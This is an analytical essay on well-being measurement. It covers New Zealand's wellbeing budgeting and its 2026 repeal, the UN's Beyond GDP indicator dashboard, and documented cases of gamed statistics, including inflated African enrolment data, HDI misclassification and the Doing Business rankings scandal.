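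When the Treasury revised the framework in 2021, it kept 12 domains and added a level for institutions and governance, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *The Treasury's approach to reporting New Zealand's well-being*. By April 2022 the dashboard had 103 indicators, according to Scoop's *A New Treasury Paper And Dashboard Reveal Wellbeing Trends In New Zealand*. The Treasury does not add the domains up, but New Zealand Treasury's *The Living Standards Framework Dashboard* sorts people into low, medium and high well-being in each one, so users can make comparisons such as how women compare with everyone else on safety.

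The Treasury also uses a second framework, He Ara Waiora. It grew out of work on tax reform, where officials wanted to include Māori perspectives, and a group of Māori experts helped develop it. Waiora is a Māori concept of well-being. *He Tauira relationship to He Ara Waiora* (2025), from XRB, the country's accounting standard-setter, lists three ends: wairua (spirit), te taiao (the natural world) and te ira tangata (the human domain). The framework also has "means", which are values, such as kotahitanga (working together), that should govern how people pursue those ends.

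He Ara Waiora would be hard to turn into a composite index. It places wairua at the centre as the source of well-being, and puts the well-being of the natural world before that of people. A weighted mean cannot represent this priority, because a large enough human gain can make up for any environmental loss. The framework also covers the means of achieving well-being, which concern how a government acts, and indicators of results would not show whether officials had worked with the people affected.

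### From indicators to a budget

*Beyond the Bottom Line*, a September 2026 opinion article by Gail Duncan in Waatea News, lists the 2019 budget's five priorities as mental health, child well-being, support for marginalised groups, an environmentally sustainable economy and employment. Duncan writes that the government planned to measure the results against the Living Standards Framework, and that it set aside about 26 billion New Zealand dollars for well-being over four years. That figure probably covers all the new spending in the budget, since the government presented the whole package as a wellbeing budget. It is therefore a poor measure of how much money went somewhere it would not otherwise have gone.

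The best-known bid was for a frontline mental health service for people with mild to moderate problems, for which ministers approved $455 million over four years. Indicators could support the choice of mental health as a priority by showing how badly some groups were faring, and could help officials describe which parts of people's lives the service might improve. But ministers could not work out from them how much to spend on the service, or which other bids to turn down to pay for it. Mental health might have been a priority even without a dashboard, since in late 2018 a government inquiry had recommended expanding such services.

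In a simplified example with invented figures, ministers can afford only one of two bids. A counselling service would raise the life satisfaction of 8,000 people by half a point on a ten-point scale for a year, a total of 4,000 point-years. A clean-up would make 60 kilometres of river safe for swimming. The dashboard can show both gains but has no exchange rate between them, so ministers are left to weigh one against the other. If they choose the counselling, they have in effect decided that one point-year is worth at least 15 metres of clean river.

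Suppose ministers face the same kind of bid the following year, at the same cost, but the alternative is a clean-up of only 40 kilometres of river, and this time they choose the river. They have then valued a point-year at no more than 10 metres of river. Over the two years they get 4,000 point-years and 40 kilometres of cleaned river. Choosing the river first and the counselling second would have given them the same 4,000 point-years and 60 kilometres for the same money.

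Any fixed exchange rate, even a badly chosen one, would have prevented this waste, which is a serious argument for using a composite index, or at least for writing the rate down. Ministers can still have good reasons to change their minds. For example, the first counselling service may have reached the people who needed it most, so that a second would do less good. In that case, officials should give an estimate lower than 4,000 for the second bid.

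### The duties of 2020

The government put its approach into law with the Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020. New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the official analysis behind the later repeal, sets out what the act required:

- The finance minister had to state, in the policy statement that precedes each budget, the wellbeing objectives that would guide it.
- The objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental and cultural well-being, or to anything else that the government thought would support long-term well-being.
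- The minister had to explain how the objectives would support long-term well-being and, when the budget came out, how they had guided its decisions.
- The Treasury had to report on the state of well-being in the country.

The last of these reports was due at least every four years. The first edition, the New Zealand Treasury's *Te Tai Waiora*, came out in 2022 and drew on both frameworks.

These duties required only an explanation. The act did not tie objectives to any indicator or say what ministers should do when objectives conflicted. A minister could ignore the dashboard completely and still comply by writing a short explanation. Bhutan's screening tool has faults, but it does score each policy, and a policy can fail the screening.

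There is little evidence that the approach changed spending. The Treasury quotes a 2024 assessment by Derek Gill, who wrote in the *Public Sector Journal* that wellbeing budgeting had made no "appreciable practical difference" to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. This is one expert's judgement, and it is hard to test because nobody knows what the same ministers would have funded under the old rules. A government that cared about child poverty, for example, would have spent money on it either way. But if the indicators had redirected large sums, their defenders should have been able to point to an example.

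The Auditor-General was more positive about the Treasury's report, calling it a significant achievement in a 2023 statement carried by Scoop. The office found that the report had informed the budget process and other policy decisions, but saw less sign that it had started a wider debate about well-being. But informing a process is a modest standard, and both findings can be true if officials read the report and ministers then made much the same choices.

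Later trends also can't tell us how wellbeing budgeting affected people's lives. Nick Clark (2025), in *Submission on the Public Finance Amendment Bill*, points to weak growth, high inflation, worse school attendance and longer hospital waiting lists after 2017. Most of that period included the pandemic or its aftermath, so these trends don't show that wellbeing budgeting failed. Duncan, arguing the other side, makes a similar mistake when she blames record homelessness and higher unemployment on a budget policy without well-being. Many other things affect homelessness, and the repeal had been in force for only two months when she wrote.

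### The case for repeal

The Treasury recommended removing the duties in January 2025. It argued that finance ministers already had to state overarching policy goals and priority areas, and that a separate set of wellbeing objectives made it harder to tell what each list was for. It also thought little would be lost by dropping the wellbeing report. For example, the 2022 edition covered young people's education, which the Ministry of Education already studies in detail.

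Officials compared repeal with a third possibility besides keeping the law as it was, which was to tighten it. Parliament could have removed the clause that let almost anything count as a wellbeing objective, or required objectives that named an outcome for which voters could later hold the government to account. The Treasury marked both options against the existing law, with double weight on transparency:

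| Criterion | Weight | Repeal | Tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal transparency | 2 | + | + |
| Consistency over time | 1 | − | + |
| Flexibility for governments | 1 | + | − |
| Durability | 1 | + | − |
| Sum, with each sign as one point | | **3** | **1** |

The Treasury's document does not include these sums, but they match its overall marks of two pluses for repeal and one for tightening. So officials used a small composite index to advise against a dashboard, and like some other indices, it counts what is largely one consideration twice. The Treasury marked tightening down on flexibility because detailed duties restrict governments, and again on durability because governments that feel restricted are more likely to repeal the duties. Without the durability row, the two options tie at 2.

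A tie suggests that the comparison was closer than the marks indicate, though it would not make repeal the wrong decision. The Treasury's review panel also found that consultation had fallen short, because officials had asked only the public service, the Auditor-General's office and Parliament's Office of the Clerk. When the Treasury consulted the public in 2018, most respondents supported a duty to state wellbeing objectives, and many warned that the duty would need support from both main parties to last.

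Clark made the strongest argument for repeal on behalf of the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank funded mainly by large businesses. He objected that when there are several dimensions without weights, a minister can justify any policy by citing whichever dimension it improves and ignoring the ones it makes worse. Some arithmetic supports him. If a policy were equally likely to help or harm each of 12 domains, independently of the others, a minister could truthfully name a domain that had improved in 4,095 of 4,096 cases.

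Clark prefers cost-benefit analysis, which converts every effect into money. This would settle the choice between the counselling and the river and open the exchange rate between them to criticism. However, its prices serve the same purpose as the weights in an index, and analysts still need a way to set them. Clark would include well-being measures that analysts can rigorously quantify, which in practice gives the rest a weight of zero. The method can also favour the rich, who can pay more for the same benefit, unless analysts correct for income.

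The government made its case more bluntly in public. In *Fiscal Responsibility And Disclosure Beefed Up*, Finance Minister Nicola Willis said that a strong economy and better public services advance well-being, and that the Treasury should stick to economic and fiscal advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas".

Opponents of repeal thought the duties made neglected people harder to overlook. Sudden and Campbell (2025) wrote *Public Finance Amendment Bill* for the New Zealand Council of Christian Social Services, which represents over 100 organisations. They feared that repeal would hide how spending affects Māori, Pasifika and disabled people and low-income households. They also reminded Parliament that the Treasury's 2022 report had described wellbeing analysis as "economics done well". Their case is a stronger reply to Willis than to Clark, because good information about who gains and loses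 is valuable to any finance minister but doesn't settle which losses to accept.

New Zealand's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* received assent on 2 April and took effect on 1 July. It repealed the duty to explain how wellbeing objectives had guided the budget, ended the Treasury's wellbeing report, and removed the words "and wellbeing" from a heading in the act it amended.

All these arguments predate the 2026 general election, so they do not show what the next government intends. That government would not need a new law to write another wellbeing budget. The Treasury stressed that repeal leaves future governments free to state wellbeing objectives, much as ministers did in 2019, before any duty existed. A government would need to restore the duties only if it wanted to bind its successors, and the events of 2026 suggest that the restored duties would not last long.

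### Goals that were also wellbeing objectives

The New Zealand government had to comply with the duty for one last budget. Its *Budget Policy Statement 2026* lists three overarching goals: a stronger and more productive economy, more efficient and effective public services, and a return to discipline in public spending. It says these are "also the Government's wellbeing objectives", because achieving them is the most important contribution the government can make to long-term well-being.

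One can read this as formal compliance. The law required wellbeing objectives, and the government gave that label to goals it already had. The wording is almost the same as in the statement for the 2024 budget, which the Treasury quotes in its case for repeal. None of the three goals mentions the environment or culture, although the government claims they serve both.

But it could also be a sincere view of what makes people's lives better. Willis defended it when she had no legal duty to, and Clark argues that economic growth is the most reliable path to better social outcomes. The second goal refers to health and education, which appear in nearly every well-being index. Someone who believes that richer countries can afford better hospitals and cleaner rivers has no reason to keep a separate list of wellbeing objectives.

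The statement would read the same under either interpretation, so it can't show which is right. A law requiring the government to name the outcomes it expected, such as a lower rate of psychological distress by 2029, might have helped. A sincere minister could then have explained how growth would bring this about, and voters could have checked whether it did. The Treasury considered this kind of requirement but recommended repeal instead.

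### The United Nations proposes a dashboard

The UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published its report in May 2026, five weeks after New Zealand's repeal received assent. The group cited New Zealand's wellbeing budgets as one example of how such measures gain lasting influence once governments build them into ordinary procedures. After the repeal, New Zealand better illustrates how quickly a new majority can remove them from those procedures.

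The group's 31 indicators fall into four components:

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, homicide |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, produced capital, environmental assets |

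Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members adopted in 2015. Many countries therefore already collect the data. To make the dashboard easier to interpret, the group included only outcomes and left out what it calls enablers, such as technological capacity and research.

The group favors a dashboard mainly because it shows a government where the country is doing well and where it isn't. A ministry of health, for example, can do more with a figure for healthy life expectancy than with an overall score. The group also admits that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall, while GDP shows clearly whether economic output has grown, which is a much narrower question.

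The data's limits matter more for making decisions than for diagnosing problems. Several indicators come out two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter. New Zealand votes every three years, so a government could face an election before such indicators showed the effects of its first budget. Nearly 80 per cent of countries have figures on violence by intimate partners, but only for 2018, so nobody can use them to tell whether a policy has helped.

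The group is more hopeful than specific about trade-offs. It expects dashboard-based budgets to reveal choices that GDP hides, such as whether to raise output now or invest in health, education or the environment. To assess these choices, it recommends tools such as cost-benefit analysis that includes well-being, and studies of who gains and who loses. This is sensible advice, but analysts using these tools still have to weigh one outcome against another. To include loneliness in a cost-benefit analysis, for example, an analyst has to decide how many dollars reducing it is worth.

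The group does rule out some trade-offs. It says that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings cannot meaningfully be reduced to metrics, and it wants legal and institutional safeguards against them alongside the indicators. It also warns against a "sustainability mirage", in which a country looks sustainable because growing wealth or skills hide the destruction of nature. Separate indicators for emissions and biodiversity are meant to keep that loss visible, but they don't limit it, and a government can see biodiversity falling and continue as before.

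### What a headline number would have to settle

The group wanted a few headline indices to go with its dashboard, but its members could not agree on any. They presented two possibilities.

The first adjusts household income for inequality. A country more equal than a fixed reference level, the global median in some base year, would have its income adjusted upwards, and a less equal one downwards. The group leaves the exact measure open. One simple version uses the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything:

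adjusted income = income × (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)

Suppose the reference Gini is 0.36 and there are two imaginary countries, Edrin and Farrow. Edrin has an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.45, so its adjusted income is 20,000 × 0.55 ÷ 0.64, or about $17,190. Farrow has an average income of $18,000 and a Gini of 0.30, so its adjusted income is about $19,690. Farrow has the higher adjusted income even though its average income is lower.

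The second possibility starts from the first and deducts an amount for each other dimension, such as health or environmental quality, in which a country falls short of a benchmark. Suppose life expectancy is three years below the benchmark in Farrow and above it in Edrin. If the index deducts 5 per cent of income for each year below the benchmark, Farrow's figure falls to about $16,730, which is lower than Edrin's. With a 4 per cent deduction, Farrow's figure is about $17,330 and remains higher than Edrin's.

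This index has an advantage over the HDI, whose equal weights the group calls "essentially arbitrary". The index expresses the weight on health as a share of income, so people can argue about whether 4 or 5 per cent is reasonable without deriving a hidden trade-off rate. The group would base the weights on people's preferences. Researchers have estimated the weight for life expectancy, but some other dimensions still lack usable weights.

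Because the index only deducts for shortfalls, the benchmark works as a sufficiency threshold and has the same problem as the HDI's cap on income. Edrin's score would stay the same if people there lived even longer, or if life expectancy fell to the benchmark.

Commentators outside the group disagree for much the same reasons. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed reactions to the report, found that some people think only a composite index can compete with GDP, while others fear that a single figure would hide the poverty and inequality the exercise was meant to expose. Some also doubted that governments could set priorities with 31 indicators. A commentary from United Nations University calls headline indices critically important because scattered indicators tend to become secondary priorities and fail to influence decisions.

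New Zealand's experience partly supports that worry. Its dashboard had more than three times as many indicators as the UN's, and if Gill is right, they had very little influence on decisions. But there is no reason to think a headline number would have survived the change of government. Ministers who objected to a report on well-being would probably have objected to a well-being score too, especially in a year when it fell.

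### The talks among states

Spain, which was leading the talks on the proposal with Guyana, invited contributions in July 2026, and more than 160 arrived by late August. According to the United Nations (2026) summary of the paper that followed in September, the emerging approach is a limited set of internationally comparable indicators that each country can adapt. Some participants want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single composite index.

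The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia. The plan is to hold consultations on particular themes, then negotiate a General Assembly resolution. A dashboard seems the more likely result, if only because states can agree to publish 31 figures without agreeing how much each one matters. Some countries have already begun, including Mexico, which has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

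The indicators would matter more if they affected funding, and the September paper suggests that they could eventually help inform decisions about development finance and technical cooperation. A lender with a fixed budget has to prioritize some countries over others. To do that with 31 separate figures, it must either adopt a rule for combining them or let its officials decide. Governments might then argue with their creditors about the weights, after avoiding that argument in New York.

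### The rule a dashboard leaves out

The simplest rule for using a dashboard without weights is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good on every indicator. Nobody could reasonably object to a choice made this way, but the rule would almost never favor either option. If two options were equally likely to be better on each of 12 independent indicators, one would beat the other on all 12 about once in 2,048 comparisons. With 31 indicators, the chance is about one in a billion. Real indicators are somewhat correlated, so this would happen more often in practice, but most budget choices involve a loss on at least one indicator.

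Ministers get past this point by using their judgement, which has advantages that an index lacks. A cabinet can notice that a river matters especially to the people who live beside it, or that a small average loss falls entirely on one town. Parliament can question the cabinet's reasons, and voters can replace it. The disadvantages are inconsistency, as with the counselling and the river, and the freedom that Clark complained about.

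An automated decision-maker would have no such judgement unless its designers supplied a substitute. A list of 31 indicators does not determine what the system should do when 20 rise and 11 fall. The designers could weight the indicators, which would turn the dashboard into a composite index. They could have the system keep every indicator above a minimum and then maximise one of them, but they would have to choose the minimums and the one to maximise. Or they could put the indicators in strict order of priority, so that if health ranked above income, no amount of income would justify any loss of health. Few people would accept that last rule once they saw how much income it gave up for a few extra minutes of life.

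The designers could also have the system prepare options and leave the choice to a person, as New Zealand's officials did for ministers. This may be the best arrangement for large annual decisions. It works less well for a system that makes thousands of small allocations a day, because nobody can review them all. The person in charge would have to give general instructions about which losses are acceptable for which gains, and so would be setting trade-off rates after all.

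## How indices and their data are gamed

A government can raise its score on a well-being index by improving people's lives, but it also has easier options. Suppose Arvel's government wants its schooling figure to rise. It can change the reported data by counting pupils who have stopped coming to class. It can also shift effort to what the index measures, perhaps by cutting the textbook budget to pay for more school places, so that average schooling rises while children learn less. If the index sorts countries into classes and Arvel is just below a boundary, officials can focus on finding the last thousandth of a point needed to cross it and ignore everything else. They can also pressure the people who compute the index.

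People can game an index without falsifying figures, by shifting effort toward what it measures or by aiming for a cutoff. The figures stay accurate but become less informative, as happened to broad money under Goodhart's law, and an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. New Zealand's relabelled goals were a separate case, since they changed no figures at all. False data and pressure on compilers leave more traces, which is probably why the best-documented cases involve one or the other.

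### Figures that bring in money

The clearest evidence of inflated social statistics comes from African schools and clinics. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2014) compared two sources for the same facts. For administrative data, head teachers and clinics report counts to a ministry. For household surveys, interviewers ask families whether their children go to school. A head teacher may gain from reporting a higher count, while a family gains little from misleading an interviewer. If the two sources diverge just when money starts to depend on the administrative count, someone has probably inflated it.

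The schooling comparison used 46 surveys from 21 African countries. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of the work, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, enrolment rose by 3.1 percentage points more in the administrative data than in the surveys, or about a third more. This means that ministries reported an average rise of roughly 12 points, while families' answers implied 9. Data from outside Africa showed no such bias. Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting* adds that official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries.

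The gap between the two sources was only 2.4 points before countries abolished school fees, and it grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. A gap like this could be an honest error, because official enrolment rates divide the number of pupils by an estimate of the number of children, and an old census can make that estimate too low. But the timing is harder to explain as an error. While parents paid fees, a head teacher who invented pupils got no money for them. Once governments abolished fees and paid schools a grant per pupil, every invented pupil brought in money.

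The 10-point estimate comes from a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in countries that abolished fees with the change over the same period in countries that did not. For example, if the gap grew by 11 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, the method would attribute 10 points to the policy. This removes the effect of anything that widened the gap equally in both groups, such as ageing census figures.

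Some of the 10 points may not come from dishonest reporting. Free schooling attracts many new pupils, and some who enrol at the start of the year will have left before the survey interview. Researchers can't use the survey to distinguish these children from invented ones.

In 2000 the GAVI Alliance, which funds vaccines in poor countries, offered eligible African governments a fixed payment for each additional child immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and relied on the governments' own reports. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the offer led to a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries.

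Governments misreported vaccination figures to a foreign donor, while schools misreported enrolment to their own government. Even an honest education minister could therefore have passed on inflated enrolment figures.

Inflated enrolment also gets into the HDI through expected schooling. UNDP takes most of its education data from UNESCO, the UN's education agency, which relies heavily on national ministries. If a country overstates enrolment by 10 percentage points at each of the seven ages of primary school, its expected schooling rises by 0.7 years. If all three of its dimension values were 0.500, its HDI rises from 0.500 to 0.506. That gain is larger than the 0.004 that put Malawi ahead of Djibouti, and it can happen without anyone in the country trying to raise the HDI.

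A funder can reduce the temptation to inflate figures by paying according to survey results instead of reports. But household surveys happen only every few years and are far too small to check a single school, so a government that pays per pupil would probably have to send inspectors to count pupils.

### Effort that follows the measure

It is much harder to show that a government neglected something because an index did not measure it. Kenya illustrates the difficulty. It made primary school free in 2003, and *Determinants of Educational Achievement in Kenya since the Introduction of FPE* (Bold, Sandefur and colleagues) reports that enrolment grew but many people feared for the quality of teaching. If quality did fall, an enrolment indicator would have recorded only the gain. But enrolment rises whenever a country abolishes school fees, whether or not anyone is watching the statistics, so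 this doesn't show that officials traded quality for a better number.

A proper test of gaming needs both rewarded and unrewarded results. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied an American health insurer that began paying groups of doctors for performance on certain quality measures. They compared rewarded and unrewarded aspects of care before and after the change, relative to a control group, and found neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption. This is mildly reassuring, but if the payments were too small to change what doctors did, the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

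The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries on business regulation, comes closer to a documented case of a government shifting effort to raise its score. After a disappointing result for China in the report published in 2017, the Bank's leaders worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects aimed at improving the country's score. The index's data for China came only from Beijing and Shanghai, so a reform confined to those two cities would have counted in full. Still, a reform that makes it quicker to start a firm is useful even if the motive was a ranking, and there is no evidence about what other work the officials dropped. For well-being indices, there seems to be no documented case of a government shifting effort from one part of people's lives to another to raise its score.

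### Class boundaries in the Human Development Index

For most of its first two decades, the HDI sorted countries into low, medium and high human development, with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer (2011), in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, give examples of how these classes were used. The drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90 per cent in countries classed as low and up to 75 per cent in those classed as medium. Ireland's aid programme focused on the low group. Countries in that group also received 3.4 times as much official aid per head as those in the medium group. The researchers don't claim that the classes caused this difference, and they knew of no agency that allocated aid by the HDI alone.

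Because the money went to countries with lower scores, a government with a score of 0.51 might have preferred 0.49, and Wolff and colleagues warn that this could tempt it to manipulate its statistics. Prestige creates the opposite incentive, as the Canadian headlines showed when Canada lost first place in 2001.

The main subject of the study is error, and it separates three sources.

| Source of error | How the researchers measured it | Countries in the wrong class |
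|---|---|---|
| Later corrections to the data | Recalculated past HDI values with corrected data and the formula of the time | 11% |
| Changes of formula | Recalculated past values with each of the three formulas used since 1990 | 21% |
| Boundaries that stayed put when the formula changed | Moved the boundaries to match their meaning in 1990 | 34% |

The 11 and 21 per cent are expected shares. For each country, the researchers used the typical size of these differences in past years to calculate the probability that its true value belonged in another class. Brazil, with a published value of 0.79, had a 37 per cent chance of belonging in the high class because of data corrections alone. Norway, at 0.97, had practically no chance of being misclassified.

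The 34 per cent figure comes from a different argument. In 1990 the countries closest to the lower boundary were Morocco and Egypt, at 0.49 and 0.50. Under the formula UNDP adopted in 1999, the same year's data give them 0.54 and 0.56. If 0.5 was the right boundary between low and medium in 1990, the equivalent under the new formula is about 0.55. The same reasoning lowers the upper boundary from 0.8 to 0.70. The misclassified 34 per cent are the countries that fall between an old boundary and its adjusted value. Among developing countries the share is 45 per cent.

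This figure depends on what the new boundaries are meant to preserve. A referee for the journal suggested choosing boundaries that would keep as many countries as possible in their original class, which gives 0.62 and 0.76. The study therefore shows convincingly that UNDP applied its classes inconsistently, but it is less convincing about which countries, or how many, belonged in a different class.

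Rankings are even less reliable. When Wolff and colleagues simulated the 2006 table 10,000 times with errors of the size they had measured, the average country moved about nine places. Values for past years also keep changing. In 2000, UNDP's historical series placed Portugal below Venezuela for 1975, but by 2006 it placed Portugal well ahead for the same year.

None of this is manipulation, but one pattern in the data does look suspicious. Developing countries' scores were spread fairly evenly in 1990 but had sharp peaks around 0.5 and 0.8 by 2006. Wolff and colleagues say they did not investigate the cause. It may be innocent, since UNDP changed the formula between those years and each change visibly reshaped the distribution. The peaks also don't show what governments wanted. If countries had been holding their scores down to keep their aid, we would expect a cluster just below the boundary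 and a gap just above it, whereas if they had wanted promotion, the gap would be just below. The study doesn't report a test for either pattern.

The corrections are weak evidence that the errors were not deliberate. In developing countries, the errors in health and education averaged about zero, so early figures were as likely to be too low as too high. The errors also didn't tend to move together, which they might have done if a government were adjusting several statistics towards a target. But the study covers only errors that somebody later corrected, so a false figure that nobody questioned would be counted as accurate.

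Wolff and colleagues recommended abolishing the classes. UNDP replied that it had systematically revised its methods and that both the new formula and the new classes were robust, according to the Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011). The reply partly answers the 34 per cent figure, because in 2010 UNDP replaced the old boundaries with four equal groups of countries by rank, but statisticians will still correct their data whatever formula is used.

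UNDP went back to fixed boundaries in 2014, and high human development now starts at 0.700. India scored 0.700 in the 2026 report, just enough to qualify. A downward revision of 0.001, a seventh of the upward revision UNDP had just made to India's 2023 value, would return the country to the medium class. There is no sign that anybody manipulated the figure, but a change this small can make news, so somebody might one day want to.

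### Doing Business and the pressure to raise China's rank

Doing Business measured how 190 economies regulated local firms, not well-being. But it was a composite index like the HDI, and the pressure on the people who compiled it is better documented than for any other such index.

In June 2020, World Bank staff internally reported irregularities in the data for the Bank's *Doing Business* report. That August, the Bank paused the report and asked its internal auditors to examine how the team collected and protected data, according to its *Doing Business data irregularities statement* (2020). In January 2021, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen people. Machen, Jones and colleagues' *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018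 and Doing Business 2020* (2021) presents their findings.

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was an important participant in the talks. Chinese officials had complained for months that their rank of 78th did not reflect their reforms. In October the draft of the new report put China at 85th. It had improved in absolute terms, but countries with similar scores had improved more. Over the following days, Bank officials considered several ways to improve the result:

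| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the data as calculated | 85 | The team approved it, but senior officials intervened |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Management ruled it out for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | Unknown | The team collected no data for Macao |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Higher than 85 | It would have raised competing countries too |
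| Change three of China's data points | 78 | The Bank published this version |

The last option worked because it left other countries' scores unchanged. A few of the team's leaders looked for data points that were open to some "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One was a Chinese law on loans secured against property. Experts disagreed about its effects and no other country had a similar law, so the team could give China more credit for it without rescoring anyone else. The other two changes were to the data on starting a business and paying taxes. Together, the three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and moved it up seven places.

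Two features of composite indices made this easier. An index with dozens of data points gives people who want a particular result many values they could change, and some of those values will always be open to argument. Where countries have similar scores, a small change in a country's score makes a large difference to its rank. Each alteration might have survived a review on its own, but the alterations were improper because the team chose them to produce the rank it needed.

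### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

The 2020 edition also listed the countries that had improved most. In the August 2019 draft, Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second. According to Machen and colleagues, Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee he sent to Jordan to check its reforms reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the time that firms supposedly needed to comply with a new tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, but this didn't affect its rank.

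The investigators suggest several motives. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, partly on matters the index measured. Djankov had also predicted in a speech there that this advice would bring significant gains in the ranking. He told the investigators that the request had come from two senior officials responsible for the Middle East, but both denied it.

Azerbaijan's case is less clear. Djankov suspected that its government had improperly influenced the local firms and professionals who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms. Djankov still had the team leave out Azerbaijan's reforms on three topics, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list of top improvers. He also brought forward a change in how the index scored the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

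If Djankov's suspicion was right, a government had corrupted the data at their source, and the compiler was trying to correct the result. He defended the omission on those grounds and cited an unwritten rule that let the team hold back doubtful reforms, though some of his colleagues had never heard of it. Because there were no written procedures, the investigators had trouble telling legitimate corrections from manipulation, and even some of the changes they criticised were "plausibly justifiable".

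### Who was responsible

The investigators found no evidence that Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president in 2017, directly ordered improper changes. His aides had pressed the team over China's rank, and one aide said he would not have discussed changing the method on his own initiative. Kim suggested that his staff might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. The investigators found no sign that the president's office or the board was involved in any improper changes to the 2020 edition.

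They said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and later head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had played a key role in the China changes. By their account, she took charge of the problem, asked the team to explore other methods, and later thanked a senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in her post.

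Djankov, who was advising Georgieva in 2017, denied any part in revising that year's report. The investigators did not believe him, because emails and the Bank's door records suggested he was involved. They also cautioned against reading their report as an accusation against Chinese or other government officials, who often took a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings. A complaint about a low rank may be fair, so compilers have to consider it without letting the complainant's importance affect the answer.

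This was difficult for the Bank because it was raising money from countries that it ranked and selling some of them advice on how to do better. Most of the employees interviewed raised the conflict of interest over advice. Machen and colleagues warn that selling advice could make it look as if countries were paying for higher ranks. Even an honest compiler has a reason to want its clients' scores to rise.

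### Closing the index and replacing it

The World Bank published the investigation and ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021. It also promised a new way of assessing the business climate, according to the Kathmandu Post's *World Bank Group suspends Doing Business report* (2021).

Machen and colleagues recommended safeguards for the report, which the Bank then discontinued. They wanted written methods, routine outside audits, senior management approval for changes in method, and public data that other researchers could check. They also suggested that nobody outside the team see the rankings before the report was final. This would have made the China episode much harder to carry out, because officials can't work backwards from a rank they haven't seen. Requiring senior approval might have helped less, since the pressure in 2017 came from senior management.

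The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024. It follows published procedures, and the Bank releases the detailed data so that outsiders can recompute the scores. It scores each economy on ten topics and three broad pillars but does not combine them into one overall ranking, so ministers have no single rank to lobby over. A government can still care about its score on a topic. Published data also help outsiders find arithmetical errors more than biased judgements about what a law means, and the Bank still advises and lends to the countries it assesses.

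### Complaints about the Human Development Index

No comparable case is on record for a well-being index. The closest is a public dispute over the 2010 HDI. Brazil, Morocco and South Africa reported to the UN Statistical Commission on member states' concerns about UN indicators. A 2012 United Nations paper lists the concerns the Commission considered, including too little consultation, international figures that differed from national ones, and the omission of some countries. UNDP's Human Development Report Office replied with a note on what it was doing about them.

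Cuba was one of 13 countries and territories in the 2009 Human Development Index that were missing from it a year later for lack of data. *Cuba Bumped from Human Development Index over Missing Data* (Global Issues, 2011) reports that Cuba's ambassador complained that UNDP had not consulted his government. He complained openly through official channels, and there is no evidence that anyone altered a score in response.

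The complaints are in tension with the lesson of Doing Business. Governments want to see their figures early because they may know of mistakes, but an embargo keeps them from bargaining over their rank. A compiler can get most of both benefits by sending each government its raw data to check, without the scores or other countries' positions.

### Why well-being indices have had few scandals

The absence of known gaming may mean that governments have had little reason to try. Most well-being indices don't determine anybody's budget. The HDI influences aid in some places, but a minister who inflates it mostly gains better press coverage. Sandefur and Glassman's results fit this explanation, since the gap between reported and surveyed enrolment was small until schools received money for each pupil.

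Indicators that change slowly also offer some protection against gaming. Life expectancy and average adult schooling change little within one term of office, so if a government diverts effort to them, its successor may get the credit. This does less to prevent someone from reporting a false figure, though a sudden jump would look odd. Expected schooling is the HDI's weak point in this respect because it responds to the current year's enrolment.

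The HDI is also harder to game because UNDP takes most of its data from the World Bank, UNESCO and the UN's population experts. A government would have to get a false number past one of them first. But these bodies rely largely on what countries report, and Doing Business shows that data can also be manipulated inside an international compiler. An outside compiler protects the data only if it doesn't need the government's money or goodwill. Indices that a country compiles about itself, such as Bhutan's, lack even this protection.

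The remaining explanation is that gaming goes unnoticed. The altered Doing Business report came out in October 2017, and the irregularities surfaced inside the Bank more than two and a half years later. Until then, readers had little reason to suspect anything, because China's published rank was the same as the year before. Establishing what had happened took a complaint from staff and then access to the Bank's emails.

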